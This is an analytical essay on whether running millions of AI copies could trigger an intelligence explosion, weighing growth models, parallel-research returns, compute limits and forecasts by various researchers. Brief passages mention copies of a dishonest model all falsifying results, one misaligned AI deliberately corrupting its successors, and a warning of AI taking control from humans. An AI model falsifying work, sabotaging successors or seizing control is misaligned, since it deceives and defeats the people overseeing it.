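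People depend on accumulated knowledge. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in central Australia, in a region where the Yandruwandha people knew how to live. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but lacked the method that others had worked out over generations to make it safe as a staple food.

But someone who had learned that method could have used it alone. Culture may produce knowledge that no individual could have discovered, but one mind can hold much of it. Language models are an extreme case, since they learn from the writing of millions of people. Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that AI is social too. It could equally be a reason to expect a lot from a single model, because a mind can get its abilities from a society and still work well by itself.

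Some evidence supports the comparison with cities. In 2007, Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that the number of patents in US metropolitan areas rises with population to the power of about 1.27, so an area with ten times the population would have about 19 times as many patents. Larger cities probably have more patents per person partly because inventors and research laboratories move there, so the finding doesn't show that adding people to a group makes each of them more inventive.

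Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes each mind as a society of smaller agents. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on others to start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. None of these agents understands towers, and the simplest need no intelligence at all.

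If Minsky is right, a whole can be vastly more intelligent than its parts, so a group of people could in principle form a mind more intelligent than its members. That doesn't mean companies do. Evolution and learning have shaped the connections inside a brain for thinking, whereas employees are complete minds that can exchange only a small part of what they know.

### Conversations inside one model

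Evans and colleagues base part of their case on experiments that two of them helped carry out. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which learn through training to write long chains of thought before they answer. They compared two of these models with ordinary versions on 8,262 problems and used another language model to look for signs of conversation in the text.

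With length adjusted for, DeepSeek-R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question followed by its answer, and about 21 points more likely to switch between perspectives. Both patterns were more common on harder problems.

Kim, Lai and colleagues then tested whether such habits improve reasoning. In a smaller model, they found an internal feature that was active on words such as "Oh!" in conversations. They gave the model 1,024 puzzles that involved reaching a target number with simple arithmetic, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the feature raised the share of correct answers from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered the share to 23.8%.

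They also trained a small model with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, but it still began to question and contradict itself more. Models that had first learned from dialogues between several characters improved faster than models that had first learned from monologues about the same problems. In one pair, the dialogue model was right 38% of the time after 40 steps of training, compared with 28% for the monologue model. In another pair, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps.

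This is fairly good evidence that a conversational style helps small models with simple reasoning, but much weaker evidence that several minds are at work inside them. The judging model labels "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but people also say this when they check their own sums. Strengthening the feature made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that roughly a fifth of the gain came through checking and similar habits, so other factors may contribute too. They leave open whether the text is a discussion between simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

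The causal tests used small models, mostly on number puzzles. Evans and colleagues go further than this evidence when they write that the conversational structure causally accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks.

None of the experiments used separate agents. The "voices" in a model's reasoning share the same training and can read everything written so far, so they can't contribute private facts or read different documents, which is how groups of agents made their clearest gains in controlled tests. If one model can get some of the benefits of a debate by arguing with itself, adding more copies should help less. That fits Tran and Kiela's finding that, given enough thinking tokens, a single agent usually did at least as well as a debate.

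## Whether more AI copies could drive an intelligence explosion

Even if a group of copies rarely beats a single agent on one problem, a very large number of copies could speed up AI progress by doing the research behind the next AI model. A better model would mean more or better researchers, who could produce its successor sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this loop could produce years of progress in months. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a developer can deploy a better program almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

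### How copies differ from employees

A company that wants another human expert has to find one or spend years training one, but an AI developer only needs the chips to run another copy, which starts with everything the first one learned. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers could be run this way. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading AI companies employ.

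That estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until they needed less computing power.

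Several well-known forecasts rest on these advantages. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI minds that are each more capable than a Nobel laureate in many fields and work much faster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has written about fully automated firms, emphasises AI's "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that there could soon be billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. He also argued that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years.

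Amodei and Christiano both assume that each copy is already extremely able. A million copies of a mediocre researcher would be a very different workforce, so the two forecasts don't cover the effect of numbers alone.

It may also be hard to combine skills that different AI copies learn separately. The post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that copies should collaborate better than people because they have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If extra training teaches one copy a skill, the developer can give the new weights to all of them. A commenter replies that training a model on one task tends to make it slightly worse at others. If a million copies each learned a different skill, there may be no way to merge them into one model of the same size that has all million skills.

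Copies also share their blind spots. By the formula for effective group size, if the correlation between their errors were 0.2, a million copies would average out their mistakes no better than five independent minds. They could still divide up work, but they may share worse faults too. In a human laboratory, an honest colleague may notice somebody falsifying results, whereas copies of a dishonest model might all be willing to do it. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.

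### The feedback condition

More researchers speed up progress, but improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how these forces compete. In the model, each AI writes one research paper a month. The papers make AIs run more efficiently, and each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AIs. The table shows two cases that differ only in how quickly the number of papers needed for a doubling rises.

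| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress slows until it nearly stops. In the second, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Nobody expects that to happen, because physical limits would stop the process first, but efficiency could rise very far before reaching them.

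The general version is the growth model used earlier for human research, with A now the level of software and L the amount of research labour:

growth rate of A = *k* L^λ A^(−β),

where *k* is a constant, λ is the parallel-work exponent and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If A doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β, so at β = 1 it halves.

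Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. L is then proportional to A, say L = *c*A, and substituting this gives

growth rate of A = *kc*^λ A^(λ − β).

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. In the toy model, twice as many AIs write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. The exponent β is about 1.58 in the case that fizzles and 0.58 in the case that explodes.

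Progress could still be fast if the condition isn't met. Eth and Davidson calculate a case in which software takes a month to become twice as good, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year.

### Rival assumptions about research labour

Eth and Davidson's value of λ = 1 is a simplification for illustration. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, together with a β of 1.01. Naam points out that a λ of 1.40 means doubling the researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. In his paper, Ord takes λ to be at most 1, and he separately estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7 for current AI swarms. The next table applies these values to the toy model's second case, in which each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last.

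| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | Time each doubling of efficiency takes, compared with the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 2.6 times the progress | 57% | Runs to infinity in about 5 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 75% | In 8 months |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 92% | In about 26 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 106% | Fizzles |

So Ord's range for λ includes both outcomes.

But the table overstates how much depends on λ, because it holds β fixed. Nobody has measured β separately with any precision. As with human research, a record of steady growth mainly reveals the ratio of λ to β. If progress depended less on the number of researchers than Chan and colleagues assume, β would also have to be lower to explain how fast software improved.

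Their values give a ratio of about 1.39. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio is right, β is about 0.43 and the condition still holds, but the explosion would be slower. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With λ at 0.6 and the same ratio, reaching that speed would take about three years. A low λ therefore suggests a slower explosion, and rules one out only if β isn't low as well.

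The ratio is uncertain. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. For two of the three, the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published in each area, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, and if extra chips produced some of the progress, the estimate overstates the researchers' contribution.

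This could help explain why λ comes out above 1, which is hard to reconcile with what else economists know about research. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the reasons to expect diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper, so the two analyses are not independent.

Extrapolating to millions of researchers is riskier still, because a power law has no ceiling. At any λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers could do a century's work in a day. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to know both how quickly technology supplies more research effort and how quickly it improves our ability to use more of that effort at once. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research would probably cause an intelligence explosion, but considers the usual argument incomplete, especially on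 timing.

Chan and colleagues also appeal to the intuition that AI progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, and argue that a large increase could therefore speed it up substantially. But losing researchers can matter much more than gaining them. In the earlier example with 5% serial work, cutting a group of 100 to ten reduces its speed by 59%, while expanding it to 1,000 raises it by only 17%.

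### Chips for experiments and time for training

The most important thing missing from the basic model is the hardware that researchers need for experiments. AI researchers learn a lot by training models and seeing what works, and adding a million researchers doesn't add any chips. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that doubling both doubles the output but doubling only the thinking adds 41%. If the number of experiments stayed fixed, λ would in effect fall from 1 to 0.5, which is enough to make the toy model's explosion fizzle out.

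More efficient software might solve this problem by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If experiments stay the same size, the same chips can run twice as many each time efficiency doubles, and λ returns to 1. But if experiments must grow along with the best models to be informative, the larger experiments use up the efficiency gains. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data available suggest a software explosion is impossible in the second case, and that nobody knows whether that case holds.

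Evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can predict results at large scale. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale and relatively small ones at small scale, so researchers who could run only small experiments might have underrated it. Very capable AI researchers could also get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early, though this advantage comes more from the researchers' ability than from their number.

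Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some of the largest models. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the loop once, and shows that progress can't become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time if each improvement were by a larger factor than the previous one.

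Developers could shorten training by giving up some of the gain in ability. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better system. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for instance by giving it better tools. With these methods, training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, but it is much less clear that they could shorten the loop indefinitely.

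### Whether numbers buy more than speed

Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but doubts that they help much with harder ones. He thinks the larger tests show logarithmic returns or worse, which would be too weak to keep the loop going. To see why in the toy model, suppose each tenfold increase in AIs adds only as many papers a month as the first AI wrote. In the case that previously led to an explosion, the first four doublings would now take 2, 2.3, 2.8 and 3.5 months. Even if each doubling needed only 10% more papers than the last, progress would speed up for about seven doublings and then slow down, because each doubling raises the workload by a fixed percentage but output by only a fixed amount.

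He also expects that self-improvement will need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and thinks parallel agents are much better at searching through variations of known methods than at making such breakthroughs. In an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the whole feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that it is not yet strong enough, but think the newest systems are probably getting close. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

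One weakness in Naam's argument is that the growth equation depends on speed, and he grants that more researchers make research faster. Understanding AI similarly argues that agents running experiments on what makes AI smarter don't become smarter themselves, but the next model does. A population of copies could therefore produce a successor that can solve problems they can't. Scores on hard problems are also a poor substitute for λ, because a team of 100 might score barely higher than a team of ten on a fixed test and still reach the smaller team's score several times sooner.

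Speed will not be enough if the next advance needs an idea that no copy would have. The basic model ignores this possibility because it treats all research labour as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the odd consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper instead divides research into tasks. More efficient AI supplies more labour for the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI widens the range of tasks it can do. If the most important tasks are outside that range, extra copies can't make up for the missing capability.

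For the same reason, Ord says that the standard model describes a "labour explosion" and that researchers have yet to model an intelligence explosion properly. He considers the model a lower limit on what might happen, because AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That might make an explosion more likely than the model implies. Still, in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

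Another reply to Naam is that AI teams are only beginning to learn how to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many groups of agents relied on elaborate written instructions, and predicted that developers would train agents to cooperate instead. OpenAI has since done so, and λ could rise as training improves. Understanding AI adds that teams do best on long tasks with checkable progress, and that AI research fits this description. Some AI research fits it very well, such as making a program run faster, but the search for a new kind of model fits less well because even a good idea may give poor early results.

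The evidence for flattening returns is also thin. The controlled tests of large teams lasted hours and included very few runs with 64 or 100 agents, and OpenAI had no smaller group to compare with the 10,000 agents in its Navier–Stokes run. But this doesn't support the opposite view, because nobody has shown returns near λ = 1.40 in a large team of agents.

Noam Brown expects something between these positions. He doesn't foresee a hundredfold speed-up of AI research any time soon but doesn't rule out a threefold one. That would fit a year and a half of progress into six months, which would be a very large change, but it would become an explosion only if the faster research led to a further speed-up.

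### Evidence that would favour each side

The most direct test would be to give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies the same AI research problem and the same chips for experiments, then measure how long each team takes to reach the same improvement. If every tenfold increase in copies cut the time to a quarter, λ would be about 0.6 across that range, and extrapolating it to larger teams would be more reasonable. If a thousand copies were hardly faster than a hundred, that would support Naam. To test reach, researchers could also give one copy as many tokens as the whole team and see whether it arrives at the same methods.

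The pace of software progress would be better evidence about the loop as a whole. If those who expect an explosion are right, the doubling time of software efficiency should get shorter with each generation, even after allowing for additional chips. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's research and development largely by itself in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only in broad terms. If that share keeps rising while software improves no faster than before, the most likely explanations are that AI has taken over the easier work or that something else, such as chips, is holding research back, and either would support Naam's view.

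Limited hardware is less of an obstacle if methods that work on small models also work on the largest ones. If they often fail at that scale, a company with millions of AI researchers could spend much of its time waiting for chips to run large experiments.

Most of this information is inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it, including how they divide their spending among human staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Without those figures, outsiders could not tell whether faster AI progress came from more copies, better copies or more chips.
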